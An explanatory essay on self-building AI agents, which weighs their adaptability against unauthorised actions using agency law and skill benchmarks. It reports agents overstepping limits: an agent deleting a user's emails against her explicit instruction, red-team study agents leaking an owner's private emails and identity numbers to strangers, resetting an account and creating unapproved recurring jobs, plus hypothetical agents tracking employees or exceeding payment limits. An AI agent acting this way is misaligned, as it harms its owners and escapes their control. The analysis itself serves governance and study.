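# Self-building AI agents: weighing adaptability and continuous learning against the risk of unauthorised actions

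## What a self-building agent is, and the choice its deployer faces

A self-building agent is an AI agent that changes its own tools, memory, workflow or underlying model while it is in use. Researchers more often use the terms "self-evolving" or "self-improving" agent, which mean much the same thing. An agent that has handled a company's invoices for six months should have learned things about them that nobody thought to tell it on the first day. But six months of changes, most of them unreviewed, may also lead it to do things that nobody authorised. Whether the benefit is worth the risk depends on what changes and who has a say in each change.

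### From language model to agent

An AI agent is built around a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. A surrounding program turns some of that text into action. DeepLearning.AI, an education company, describes the cycle in *Hermes Agent Challenges OpenClaw* (2026). The program assembles a prompt from the agent's instructions, descriptions of its tools, stored knowledge about the user and the conversation so far. If the prompt is too long, the model first summarises the older messages. The program then sends the prompt to the model, which produces either an answer for the user or a call to a tool, such as a web search, a database query or a command on a computer. If the output is a tool call, the program executes it and runs the model again with the result added to the prompt. The cycle repeats until the model produces an answer.

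A request like "book the cheapest refundable train to Leeds on Tuesday" might take thirty turns of this cycle, and a few of those turns have effects outside the program, such as charging someone's card.

An ordinary agent carries nothing over from one train booking to the next. If the railway's website rejected three attempts because the date was in the wrong format, the agent may well get the same three rejections next week. A self-building agent keeps something from the experience that changes how it acts later.

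### The four parts that can change

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) divides an agent into four parts that can change: model, memory, tools and workflow. The invoice agent can illustrate all four.

The simplest way for an agent to build itself is to add to its memory. For example, after a bookkeeper corrects it twice, it might store a note that one supplier always bills in euros. SE-Agent, a coding agent that Shao and colleagues tested, does this more elaborately by drawing strategies from its past attempts at programming problems and consulting them when working on new ones.

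An agent changes its tools when, for example, it writes a small program to read a supplier's oddly formatted spreadsheet and keeps the program for next month. It might instead adopt such a program from a public code repository, and the firm would then be running code that none of its staff has read.

The workflow is the order of steps and, where several models work together, the division of labour among them. The invoice agent might start matching each invoice to a purchase order before it checks the amount, because that sequence has caught more errors. A research system called AFlow automates the search for better workflows by writing them as code, testing variants and using the results to choose what to try next.

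Finally, the agent can change the model itself, meaning the numerical parameters set by training. It generates its own training material, and the model learns from it. In Absolute Zero, another system that Shao and colleagues examined, a single model alternates between proposing coding tasks and solving them. Retraining is the most sweeping of these changes because it can shift the agent's behaviour on every task, including those unrelated to invoices. It is also the hardest to inspect, because nobody can read a few billion altered parameters and say what they will do, whereas a bookkeeper can read and delete a note about euros and a programmer can read a script.

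Shao and colleagues write all this as one rule. Let θ stand for the agent's changeable parts taken together:

θ = (M, mem, T, W)

where M is the model, mem the memory, T the tools and W the workflow. When the agent works on a task it leaves a trajectory τ, the record of what it met and what it did at each step. It also gets feedback r, either from outside (the payment went through, the bookkeeper complained) or from an internal check such as the agent's own critique of its work. The update is then

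θ′ = f(θ, τ, r)

The new agent is a function of the old agent, what it just did, and how well that seemed to go. In the euro example, τ is the mishandled invoice, r is the bookkeeper's correction, and f is whatever procedure turns the correction into a stored note. The model, tools and workflow stay the same, so θ′ differs from θ by one line of memory.

The rule applies again after every task, so that θᵢ₊₁ = f(θᵢ, τᵢ, rᵢ). A wrong note from week two therefore affects the work of week three, which the agent then learns from. For the same reason, two identical copies of an agent placed in different departments will be different agents by the end of the month.

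Shao and colleagues describe the designer's aim as choosing f to maximise the sum of u(τᵢ, rᵢ) over all tasks, where the utility u typically measures performance. No term in that sum represents what the deploying organisation permits. Unless somebody builds permission into u or f, a change that raises performance by overstepping the agent's permissions counts as an improvement. This is one route to what Shao and colleagues call misevolution, in which an agent's changes to itself lead to unintended or harmful behaviour without any attacker.

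*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses essentially the same update rule, but adds three conditions that a change in an agent's behaviour must meet to count as self-building. The agent's own experience has to drive the change. The change has to persist and alter how the agent acts, which rules out an agent that answers in French until the end of the conversation because a user asked it to. And the agent has to start at least some of the learning itself. Gao and colleagues apply these conditions somewhat loosely because they regard fully autonomous self-change as still an aspiration. They discuss systems ranging from "proto-evolution", such as prompts refined using feedback, to agents that diagnose and rebuild themselves unaided.

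### Nakajima's levels

The term "self-building" comes from the work of Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist who writes experimental agents in his spare time. According to Every's *Building AI That Builds Itself*, his first well-known agent, BabyAGI, dates from March 2023. It generated its own task list and worked through it without human intervention. Nakajima archived it in September 2024, according to the project notes copied in Ecosyste.ms' *BabyAGI* record, and replaced it with a new framework, usually known as BabyAGI 2. He explains on the project's PyPI page, *BabyAGI*, that extending the old version convinced him that the best route to a general agent is "to build the simplest thing that can build itself".

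BabyAGI 2 keeps small programs, called functions, in a database. When a user asks it to fetch today's score from a sports site and email it to someone, one routine first checks whether a stored function will do the job. If none will, it breaks the job into small reusable pieces, writes a function for each and combines them. A second routine takes a description of a person, such as a salesperson at a software company, generates a few tasks the person might bring to an assistant, and builds functions for them before anyone asks. Nakajima calls both routines experimental and says in his project notes that the framework is not meant for production use.

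BabyAGI 2o, the sibling of BabyAGI 2, writes its tools while it works through a task. He demonstrated it in an October 2024 interview, according to the date in Every's *Transcript of 'Building AI That Builds Itself'* (2024). According to the website Starlog, 2o does not save its tools to a database as BabyAGI 2 does, which makes it a borderline case under the persistence condition, whatever its label.

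Around the same time, Nakajima gave a talk at a Foundation Capital event, where he appeared with Joanne Chen, a partner at the venture firm. He sorted agents into four levels, which the firm's *The paradox of self-building agents* illustrates mostly with a program for reading an unfamiliar data format.

| Level | What prompts a new tool | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing: developers supply every tool | The agent has no way to read the new format |
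| 1 | A user asks for the tool | The user tells the agent to write a reader for the format; the agent writes it and keeps it |
| 2 | A task needs the tool | The user only asks a question about the data; the agent writes the reader unprompted and then answers |
| 3 | The agent expects a future need | The agent builds a module for live data feeds because it expects them to replace file uploads |

At level 3, the agent may also change its own architecture or algorithms. Nakajima advised starting with low-risk tasks and letting an agent earn trust gradually.

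The levels describe an agent's initiative well, but they are a poor guide to how much control anyone has over it. Foundation Capital compares level 1 to an intern asking permission, but asking for a tool is not the same as approving the one the agent builds, and the user may never look at its code. A level 3 agent whose proposals all need a competent reviewer's approval could be under much tighter control than a level 1 agent with a careless user. So a deployer has to decide separately how approval will work.

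### A learning loop in daily use

Unlike BabyAGI, which was a sketch, Hermes Agent is a product people run every day, and its documentation is detailed enough to follow the whole loop. Nous Research, an AI lab in New York, released it as open-source software in February 2026. It runs on the user's own machine or a rented server, works with many language models, and takes instructions through a terminal or messaging services.

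Suppose a developer asks an agent to put a new version of a website on the company's test server. The agent's first attempt to connect fails, so it investigates, finds that the server uses an unusual port, and connects. It copies the files but doesn't restart a required service. When it detects that the old page is still showing, it restarts the service and reports success.

The next step is extraction, which happens in two ways. First, Nous Research uses the agent's standing instructions to ask it to record any non-trivial workflow for future use. According to Nous Research's *Skills System*, this covers procedures of several steps that are worth repeating, cases where the agent hit errors and then found a way that works, and cases where the user corrected its approach. Second, about every ten turns, a background copy of the agent reviews the conversation and records whatever seems worth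 keeping, so extraction does not depend on the agent stopping to take notes. In the update rule, f is here another run of a language model, by default the same one that did the work, so the agent is to a fair extent judging its own work.

The agent stores the result in one of two forms. Short facts, such as "The test server uses port 2222", go into two memory files, one about the user and one about everything else. Nous Research's *Persistent Memory* gives limits of 1,375 and 2,200 characters for these files, which is room for perhaps twenty entries in all, so the agent soon has to condense or drop old entries to add new ones. Longer procedures become skills. A skill is a folder with a text file that covers when to use the procedure, which steps to take, what tends to go wrong and how to confirm that it worked. The folder can also hold scripts. Nous Research wants skills to contain lessons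 without the story behind them, so the file should warn that the service needs a restart but not describe how the agent found out.

An agent's changes last only if they are saved to a file. Nous Research warns that smaller language models often reply "I'll remember that" without calling the tool that saves anything, so the next session starts from the old state.

To keep the prompt short, the agent normally sees only a list of skill names with one-line descriptions, and loads a skill's full text when a task requires it. The program copies both memory files into the prompt at the start of each session and does not update that copy during the session, so a fact that the agent saves in one conversation takes effect in the next.

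The agent also patches skills that turn out to be incomplete or wrong, usually by replacing a few lines. According to Nous Research's *Curator*, the background review can rewrite any skill it learns from, including skills a person wrote by hand. Users can "pin" a skill to prevent its deletion, but pinning does not block edits. A separate maintenance process marks skills the agent made for itself as stale after 14 days without use and archives them after 30. (DeepLearning.AI's article gives 90 days, which is no longer the default.) An optional pass, off by default, merges overlapping skills. The software logs each change to a skill along with the earlier contents, so a user can reverse a single edit.

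Hermes Agent changes its memory and its stock of procedures, and a procedure that contains a script is effectively a tool. These changes don't retrain the language model. Nous Research's *Hermes Agent* advertises an agent that "gets more capable the longer it runs". The changes make that claim plausible, but a description of how they work doesn't show how much they help.

### Changes that do not count

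Three other developments look like self-building and raise different questions for a deployer.

When a company releases a new version of its language model, every agent that runs on it may behave differently. This can be disruptive, but the agents didn't make the change themselves. Gao and colleagues distinguish self-evolving agents from the traditional process by the "locus of autonomy". In the traditional process, engineers curate the training data and schedule the updates, whereas a self-evolving agent learns continuously from its own interactions. A vendor's update also affects agents whether or not they build themselves, so it seldom gives either kind an advantage.

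A long list of tools does not make an agent self-building either. Nous Research counts 47 built-in tools in Hermes Agent, and an agent with ten times as many would still be at level 0 if developers had supplied them all. Such an agent can still do plenty of damage. If it can issue payments, it can issue wrong ones before it has learned anything. The boundary is less clear for agents that can run code, since they can write a script during a task and then discard it. A script counts as a self-change only if the agent saves it for later use, because a discarded script does not affect the next task.

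Finally, AI companies use models to write code and run experiments when developing later models. People sometimes call this AI building AI, and Gao and colleagues place self-evolving agents on a path towards hypothetical systems that outperform humans across a wide range of tasks. But a firm with an invoice agent receives the results of AI research as a new model from its vendor. The firm's own decision concerns the notes, scripts and procedures that accumulate on its servers.

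### Three options, and why only the differences count

An organisation can deploy one of three basic kinds of agent. A frozen agent changes only when people update it. An approval-gated agent proposes changes to itself, which take effect once a person or a fixed test accepts them. A freely self-building agent makes changes to itself that take effect immediately.

Hermes Agent lets users choose between these options by changing a few lines of configuration. By default, the agent writes skills and memories without asking, and the user sees at most a short notice afterwards. The one exception is that the background review needs approval to alter or remove an existing memory entry. If the user turns on approval for skills, every new or altered skill is held until someone accepts or rejects it. Memory has a separate approval setting. Users can also turn off the built-in memory and use file permissions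 to make shared skill folders read-only, which comes close to freezing the agent. Because the settings are separate, a deployer can combine the options, for instance by letting the agent take notes freely while a programmer reviews anything that contains code.

For the choice among these options, whatever they have in common drops out. Suppose, with invented figures, that a frozen invoice agent saves a firm 200 hours of work a month and causes 20 hours of cleaning up after its mistakes, some of them actions that nobody authorised. A freely self-building version saves 230 hours and causes 35 hours of cleaning up. People who like the second agent will point to the 230, and people who distrust it will point to the 35. Neither number settles anything. The firm would get 200 of those hours, and suffer 20 of the others, with the frozen agent too. Self-change contributes 30 hours of gain, which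 is the adaptability gain, and 15 hours of harm, which is the added risk, so the firm comes out 15 hours ahead. An approval-gated version might save 225 hours, cause 22 hours of cleaning up and take 10 hours of a reviewer's time, which puts it 13 hours ahead of the frozen agent. If the reviewer could do the job in 5 hours, it would be the best of the three. (The totals still matter for a prior question, whether to deploy any agent at all.)

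The right comparison for a self-building agent is with the best frozen agent that the firm could run instead. A comparison with last year's abandoned setup will show a large gain, but much of that gain may have nothing to do with self-change. A frozen agent can be quite good, because people can update it. If a member of staff wrote the thirty most useful lessons into its instructions once a month, and it then saved 215 hours after allowing for her time, the self-building agent's gain would shrink from 30 hours to 15. Its added risk would still be 15 hours, so it would have no advantage.

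## When an agent's action counts as unauthorised

An agent's action is unauthorised if it falls outside the agent's authority, meaning what the deploying organisation has permitted, expressly or by reasonable implication. This does not depend on whether the action causes harm or whether the agent is able to take it. For example, an invoice agent whose password also opens the payroll can read everyone's salary, but doing so is unauthorised unless the organisation has permitted it.

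### Borrowing from agency law

The difficult part of that definition is "reasonable implication", which lawyers have long worked on. When one person (the agent) acts for another (the principal), courts regularly have to decide what the agent had permission to do. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) gives the standard American rules. An agent has actual authority if, when it acts, it reasonably believes that the principal wants it to act that way, and the belief rests on something the principal said or did.

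Actual authority can be express or implied. Express authority covers what the principal directed, and implied authority covers whatever is necessary or incidental to it. In an example from Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a driver who has to take a package across the country may buy petrol at the principal's expense, even though nobody mentioned it. The same text also gives the extreme example of a mechanic who is asked to fix the brakes and opens a laboratory to develop new braking technology. This is an exaggerated version of how a self-building agent could exceed its authority.

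In most cases, whether an agent had authority is not clear-cut. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2025) describe a boss who hands an assistant an urgent document at 3 p.m. and then picks up the phone. The document is due 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant chooses a $150 courier over services at $100 and $75. They conclude that the assistant probably had implied authority, given the urgency and the lack of direction. The choice doesn't become unauthorised if the boss later wishes he had mentioned price.

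Apparent authority also depends on a reasonable belief traceable to the principal's conduct, but the belief is the third party's, according to Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025). Suppose a firm introduces its invoice agent to suppliers as "our accounts department", and the agent promises one of them payment within ten days, although the firm permits only thirty-day terms. The promise may legally bind the firm, but the firm never permitted it, so it belongs in the firm's own count of unauthorised actions.

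Both kinds of authority have to come from the principal. The Ninth Circuit's *4.6 Apparent Agency*, a model instruction for American juries, warns that apparent agency "can never arise solely from the acts of the alleged agent". This matters even more for software that can rewrite its own instructions. If an agent's authority were whatever its instruction file contained, the agent could widen that authority by adding a line or remove a prohibition by deleting one. Its authority therefore has to be judged by what the deployer wrote or knowingly approved, whatever the file contains today.

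Authority can also end. Under the American Law Institute's rules, it ends when the principal revokes it and the agent has notice, or when circumstances change so much that the agent should realise the principal would no longer agree. Stored skills can easily remain in use after the permission for them has ended. For example, an agent might save a procedure in March for emailing monthly sales figures to an outside accountant. If the firm dismisses the accountant in June and the dismissal letter passes through the inbox the agent manages, the July email is unauthorised, even though the procedure is unchanged.

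### Where the comparison with a human agent fails

Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, points out that under the Restatement a computer program cannot be a legal agent and is "at present" an instrument of the people who use it. Kolt cites scholars who think agency law could cover software, since it already allows for agents who use discretion and stray from their instructions. Others reply that this would presume software can bear responsibility, which they say makes no sense. A deployer can use agency law's terms without settling this debate, but has to be careful on three points.

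*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) notes that a human agent consents to act under the principal's control, but software does not. This has little effect on the definition of an unauthorised action, because the principal grants the authority.

More seriously, an AI agent does not fear penalties. A person who exceeds her authority may lose her pay, become personally liable for the deal or even face prosecution, and Desai and Riedl observe that none of this deters a program. The American Law Institute states a duty to act only within actual authority, but writing that duty into an AI agent's instructions does not create a penalty for breaching it. On the other hand, Desai and Riedl also note that developers can require software to report information to its user and leave it little room to disobey, whereas a human agent has plenty of room.

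The third problem is the phrase "reasonably believes". Kolt describes what an AI agent knows, let alone what it believes, as an open scientific question. The Restatement's fallback is how a reasonable person in the agent's position would interpret the principal's words in context. A deployer can therefore ask whether a competent and honest employee, given the same instructions and information, would have thought the organisation wanted the action taken. Such an employee would sometimes stop and ask, and Kolt notes that human agents can have a duty to do so.

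This stand-in is imperfect because employees learn many unwritten things, such as which director dislikes surprises. The United Nations University's *Why Agentic AI Needs Boundaries Before Freedom* recommends that an agent's permissions be explicit rather than assumed, which reduces what is left to implication but can't eliminate it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) describes it as uncertain how the legal doctrines will adapt to agents that learn or modify themselves.

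### Permission, error, harm and manipulation

An agent can exceed its authority, make a mistake, cause harm or be tricked, and each can happen without the others. People often use "unauthorised" for all of these, and for anything else they wish an agent hadn't done. Suppose the invoice agent may pay invoices of up to £5,000 and must ask a manager about anything larger.

| What the agent does | Outside its authority? | Task done wrongly? | Harm? | Induced by an outsider? |
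|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays a genuine £6,200 invoice on the due date without asking | Yes | No | No | No |
| Enters £1,450 as £1,540; the bookkeeper corrects it before payment | No | Yes | No | No |
| Pays a £3,000 deposit as instructed; the supplier goes bankrupt the next day | No | No | Yes | No |
| Resends a receipt because a supplier emailed to ask for it | No | No | No | Yes |

An action can be wrong, harmful, induced and unauthorised at once. For example, a fraudster writes in a supplier's name and gives new bank details, and the agent changes them and sends £4,000 to the wrong account. If the firm had told the agent never to change bank details without a manager's approval, the change was also unauthorised. If the firm had told it to update the details whenever a supplier writes in, the agent had permission to make the change, and the problem is the permission the firm gave it.

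The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. A payment limit doesn't prevent typing errors, and an agent that reads invoices more accurately can still pay a correct £6,200 invoice without asking first.

An agent's action should be described at the level at which the deployer gave permission. In the second row, the firm permitted the agent to enter amounts from invoices, and the agent did that badly. If the action were described more finely, as typing £1,540, nobody would have authorised it, and by that standard every mistake would be unauthorised. A reasonable misreading of an ambiguous instruction is also an authorised mistake, because actual authority depends on what it was reasonable to understand, not on what the principal privately had in mind.

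### The change and what comes of it

An agent may exceed its authority by changing itself without permission, or by taking an unauthorised action that results from an earlier, permitted change.

The United Nations University gives an example of an agent whose search for an old email fails. The agent changes its search script, which then produces an error, so it tries to fix the code. A component is missing, so it installs one. The installation conflicts with something else, so it changes another part of the system. It may eventually conclude that only a complete reinstallation will help and go ahead without approval. Changing its own script is arguably incidental to the search. Installing software might be too, unless the organisation has a rule about it, as many do. Reinstalling the system is not. The agent could also have exceeded its authority by giving itself access to more mailboxes,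 even if it never opened them, because widening access is itself an action.

An agent can also end up acting without authority when every change to it was permitted. Suppose a bookkeeper approves a note saying that one supplier's invoices are always accurate and that the agent can skip the usual checks. Six months later the supplier sends a £9,000 invoice, and the agent pays it without asking the manager because it treats the £5,000 limit as one of the usual checks. Nobody would have approved that if asked. A customer-service agent with permission to learn from satisfaction scores might likewise start granting refunds outside the firm's policy.

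The American Law Institute's rule on consent is a good guide to whether the bookkeeper's approval covered the £9,000 payment. Under that rule, a principal's consent excuses otherwise disloyal conduct only if the agent has disclosed the material facts, and only for a specific act or a specified type of act expected in the ordinary course. By that standard, the bookkeeper approved skipping some checks on a supplier's ordinary invoices, but not everything the note might later lead to. If she had no power to raise the payment limit herself, she could not have given that wider approval.

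A firm should therefore count unauthorised changes and unauthorised actions separately. An agent might install one forbidden component and use it only for permitted work, or it might make fifty unauthorised payments because of a single approved note.

### The efficiency agent

Foundation Capital offers a hypothetical case that tests the definition. A large company tells an agent to maximise efficiency and lets it create tools to monitor and limit departments' spending. The agent then starts monitoring employees' behaviour.

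The spending monitor is expressly authorised, but tracking how people spend their time is unauthorised, even though it could well make the company more efficient and the mandate did not exclude it. Implied authority covers what a reasonable person would take the company to want, and a reasonable employee told to cut departmental spending would not start tracking her colleagues without checking with someone. The agent needed permission from whoever in the company may decide on monitoring staff.

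Whether the employees gave permission is a separate matter. If management had approved the monitoring, it would have been an authorised action, though it could still have invaded the employees' privacy and damaged their trust in the company. In Foundation Capital's companion example, an agent told to optimise a supply chain systematically passed over smaller vendors and hurt the company's reputation. This was probably an authorised action that did harm, because choosing suppliers was the agent's job and the company had not said that small ones mattered.

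Even in the monitoring case, the boundary is unclear. Expense claims include employees' names, so a tool that flags unusual claims is already monitoring employees in a sense. An agent that moves from flagging a hotel bill to reading private messages has exceeded its mandate, but sensible managers could disagree about at what point it did so.

### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, had an agent go through her email. It ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to a user's files, accounts and messaging apps. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent deleted hundreds of emails. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer to kill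 the processes.

The same setup had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue's real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, the summarising of older messages, and she said her instruction was lost in the process.

Yue had expressly withheld permission to delete her emails, so the deletions were unauthorised even if every email was junk. Her prohibition still applied when the agent's prompt contained only the task of tidying the inbox, just as an assistant who forgets being told not to throw anything away still has no permission to do so. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in an incident monitor, classifies the case on similar grounds, as deletion without consent and against a safety rule the user had set. It describes the agent as ignoring her commands, which isn't quite accurate if the instruction had dropped out of the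 prompt.

The case is weaker evidence about self-building than its fame suggests. Compaction is part of how the program handles long conversations, so a frozen agent with the same inbox could have lost the same instruction. The incident is therefore evidence of the risk of agents in general, but not obviously of the added risk of self-change. However, Yue had earlier deleted every "be proactive" line she could find in the agent's instruction files, and had not worked out whether she missed one. If she missed one that the agent had written itself, self-change would have played a part.

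The agent did change itself afterwards, by storing a hard rule in its memory that it must show its plan and get explicit approval before executing it. A rule in a file is more likely to survive a long conversation than one typed into a chat, so this may have made the agent safer, at least for as long as it didn't change the file.

### Agents that obeyed the wrong people

Yue's agent acted without anyone's permission, whereas agents in *Agents of Chaos*, a study from the same month, repeatedly had permission from someone who had no right to give it. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues set up six OpenClaw agents with email accounts, a shared chat server, lasting memory and unrestricted command-line access to their own isolated machines. The agents could edit their own operating instructions. Each had an owner, who configured it and could change or revoke its permissions, and anyone else who dealt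 with it was a non-owner. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to break them.

The abstract mentions eleven representative case studies, while the project's timeline lists sixteen: eight harmful, four concerning the agents as a community and four in which the agents' defences held. Neither number is a failure rate, because Shapira and colleagues were looking for single counterexamples. They also acknowledge that they departed from OpenClaw's security advice against letting an agent deal with several users.

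In one case, a non-owner complained to an agent called Ash about lost emails, accused it of breaching his privacy and said he had a deadline. Ash gave him a list of 124 email records, mostly unrelated to him, and then the full text of nine emails. Another agent refused when a non-owner asked directly for a Social Security number that the researchers had planted in its owner's mail. When the non-owner asked for the whole email instead, the agent sent it with the Social Security number, bank account and medical details unredacted.

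In one case, a non-owner asked Ash to keep a made-up password secret and then to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it proposed resetting the whole email account as a "nuclear" option and went ahead when she confirmed. The reset disabled the owner's local email setup but left the secret in the mailbox on the provider's website. Ash sought approval for a drastic step, as a careful agent should, but it asked the non-owner rather than its owner.

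The owner's permission was missing each time, although not for everything the agents did for strangers. The owners had put them on a shared server and had them introduce themselves to other members of the lab, so listing some files for a colleague might fall within their implied authority. Handing over the owner's correspondence does not. (The lab had invited the attacks, so "unauthorised" refers to the roles that people played in the study.)

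Most of these failures do not depend on self-change, since a frozen agent that fails to check who is giving the orders could leak the same emails. In one exception, a non-owner told Ash and another agent, Flux, to keep responding to each other's messages. During an exchange of about an hour, they designed a coordination protocol and saved it as a new skill, and Flux set up a recurring job to check for messages indefinitely. Their owner had not asked for a skill or a permanent job on the server, so these self-changes were unauthorised from the start.

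### Who does the counting

When an agent's mandate is vague, the number of its actions that count as unauthorised depends on who reviews them. Kolt describes an agent told to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months from an investment of $100,000, without being told which platform to use, which customers to target or what kind of marketing to do. One reviewer might treat anything the user did not mention as unauthorised, while another might allow anything legal that brings in money.

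The disagreement can change a deployer's decision. In a hypothetical example, a strict reviewer finds 40 unauthorised actions in a self-building agent's monthly log and 25 in a frozen agent's, so self-change adds 15. A lenient reviewer of the same logs finds 6 and 5, so self-change adds only 1. The deployer may want an approval step if it relies on the strict count, but probably not if it relies on the lenient one.

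Reviewers may also have a stake in the answer. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), principals trying to escape liability typically argue that there was no agency relationship or that the agent exceeded its authority. A firm facing a claim therefore has a reason to call an action unauthorised, while a team reporting on its own agent's safety has a reason to call it permitted. Kate Crawford, a researcher at the University of Southern California, makes a related complaint about companies that blame their failures on the algorithm, as reported by Ahmed (2026) in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*.

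A precise mandate reduces disagreement about which actions are unauthorised, but it also affects how many are counted. A firm that forbids all software installation will record violations that a firm without the rule will not, even if their agents behave identically. Counts from two organisations or studies are comparable only if the agents had similar permissions.

Approving an action afterwards can also distort the count. In law, as the American Law Institute explains, a principal can ratify an earlier act, which then has effect as if the agent had been authorised when it acted. A manager who reviews the £6,200 payment and says it was fine does something similar. If the firm then removes the payment from its count, it will record only the oversteps that turned out badly and underestimate how often the agent exceeds its limit. The firm should count actions according to the authority the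 agent had when it acted. To check how reliable the total is, two people can separately classify the same sample of actions against a mandate written beforehand and measure how often they disagree.

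## How much an agent gains by adapting itself

Researchers usually compare a learning agent with a copy that cannot learn. This is a fair test of the learning method, but a deployer could instead have staff update the agent by hand.

### The right comparison

Suppose a firm ran three versions of its invoice agent for a year. Let S be the value of the self-building version's work, F the value for the best frozen version, which staff keep up to date, and N the value for a version that nobody touches after the first day. All three are net of running costs and of the staff time that goes into upkeep. The adaptability gain is

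G = S − F

Most experiments measure S − N instead. To get from that figure to the gain, one has to subtract what people's updates achieve:

G = (S − N) − (F − N)

In the earlier invoice example, the agent's changes to itself saved 30 hours a month compared with a version that nobody updated. Staff notes would have saved 15 hours, so letting the agent adapt itself saved only 15 more. This figure doesn't include harm from unauthorised actions.

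### Why the gain might be large in the long run

The most ambitious case for agents that learn from their own experience is *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and reward. They argue that language models have learned mostly from human writing, that useful human material is running out in fields such as mathematics and coding, and that a model that imitates people has trouble getting far beyond what people know. In their view, an agent that learns from experience can keep learning, because it gets into new situations as it improves. Their example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for proving theorems, which started from about 100,000 formal proofs by people and generated around a hundred million more through reinforcement learning. They expect future agents to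 learn over months or years from signals in their surroundings, such as a user's exam results, and to depend much less on human ratings.

If this is right, the gain could keep growing, since staff can write down only what they know. But AlphaProof could check every proof exactly and try again millions of times, whereas an invoice agent that pays the wrong supplier may get no feedback for six weeks, or ever. A vendor can also train its next model by reinforcement learning in simulated offices and sell it to everyone, which improves frozen agents running on that model too. So Silver and Sutton could be right about experience while S − F stays small.

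A more ordinary argument is that an organisation's tasks change faster than its staff can write instructions. *Better, Faster, Stronger* (Huang, Wang et al., 2026) mentions agents that run a real coffee shop in Stockholm. New menu items and unfamiliar requests keep arriving, so an agent with a fixed way of working gets worse at the job. Staff can update such an agent, but if 30 new kinds of task appear each month and staff have time to cover only 10, the backlog grows by 20 a month.

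I find this argument stronger than Silver and Sutton's for most deployers, because it holds even if the agent writes no better instructions than a person would.

It only requires the agent's instructions to be better than none. The size of the backlog overstates the problem, though, because sensible staff write instructions for the most common tasks first. The ten kinds of task they cover may account for most of the work.

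### Skills from people and skills from agents

*SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran agents on 84 tasks from 11 fields, including healthcare, manufacturing and finance, and scored them with automatic tests. Across seven combinations of model and agent program, the agents passed 24.3% of the tasks without skills and 40.6% with skills that people had curated, an improvement of 16.2 points before rounding. When the model instead wrote its own procedural notes before starting the task, which five of the combinations supported, the pass rate was 1.3 points lower than without skills.

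These agents wrote their notes before attempting the task, so they had no errors or corrections to learn from. The condition therefore shows what a model can write down from general knowledge, not whether agents can teach themselves anything useful. A model that already has the knowledge gains little by writing it down. Li and colleagues also found that the notes were often vague, for example recommending a data-processing library without saying how to use it. A note that one supplier bills in euros, by contrast, records something no model could have known in advance.

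*SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing learning. It has 20 tasks, such as filling in court forms and planning trips, with 100 variants in all. A model wrote skills for a task after receiving one variant of it, and a separate agent then used those skills on every variant. That agent passed 10.2% of the time without skills and 74.5% of the time with human-written ones.

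Zhong and colleagues tested four ways of producing the skills, each with six models. The model could write them in one pass, revise them after its own attempt, revise them after questioning a teacher that had access to the human-written skills, or follow a structured writing process. Averaged over the models, the methods reached between 27.3% and 31.1%. Revision after the model's own attempt did best, closing about a third of the gap between no skills and human-written ones. The best single combination of model and method reached 38.8% and closed about 45% of the gap. In that case the model wrote the skills in one pass without feedback, so the gain did not come from trial and error.

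S − N averages about 21 points and F − N about 64, so G is about −43. This comparison favours human-written skills, because Zhong and colleagues selected tasks that the agent mostly failed without a skill and kept only those that an agent could solve with the human-written one. The figures also leave out the effort of writing skills, and apply only if somebody has written one for every task.

The last assumption matters most, and the same figures show how much. Suppose staff manage to write skills of this quality for a share c of the tasks and leave the rest without any. The frozen agent's average score is then

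F = 74.5c + 10.2(1 − c)

An agent that relies entirely on its own skills scores 31.1, so it wins only if staff cover less than about a third of the tasks. But a self-building agent can use the staff's skills where they exist and write its own for the rest:

S = 74.5c + 31.1(1 − c)

The difference is G = 20.9(1 − c). If staff cover half of the tasks (c = 0.5), self-change gains about 10 points, all on tasks they had not covered. If they cover 90%, it gains about 2 points. The calculation also assumes that the agent leaves the staff's skills alone. Hermes Agent's background review may rewrite them, and a poor revision of a good skill could lower the score by more than several new skills raise it.

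An agent's own skills are also not always better than none. Zhong and colleagues found the largest gains on tasks with clear, repeatable steps. But in a small category that included organising messy files, the agent passed 16.7% of tasks without skills and averaged less with each of the four methods.

Staff who download skills instead of writing them may not do much better. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) argue that the curated skills in SkillsBench fit their tasks unrealistically well. For example, one task is to identify days of flooding at river stations, and its skills supply the address of the flood thresholds and code for detecting floods. Liu and colleagues had agents search a collection of about 34,000 public skills. When the collection excluded the curated skills, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 passed 38.4% of the tasks, compared with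 35.4% without any skills, and two other models scored slightly lower than they did without skills. Most of a skill's value seems to come from how well it fits the task. An agent that has just done the task knows its details, which is a point in favour of self-change if the agent can record them properly.

### Learning over a run of tasks

*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the way an agent in use faces one task after another, with sequences of 100 tasks in each of five fields: law, finance, healthcare, office work and mathematics. The tasks became harder and often needed the same skills as earlier ones. After each task, the agent received feedback from the evaluator and could create or revise skills. For comparison, Guan and colleagues ran the same tasks with an agent that they reset every time.

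The learning agent scored higher than the reset agent in 13 of 15 combinations of model and field. On average, it scored 0.071 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, an improvement of about 16%. Guan and colleagues then added a version that kept its past work and the feedback in its prompt but couldn't write skills. On two models and three fields, the reset agent averaged 0.469, the agent with skills 0.582 and the agent with only the record 0.585.

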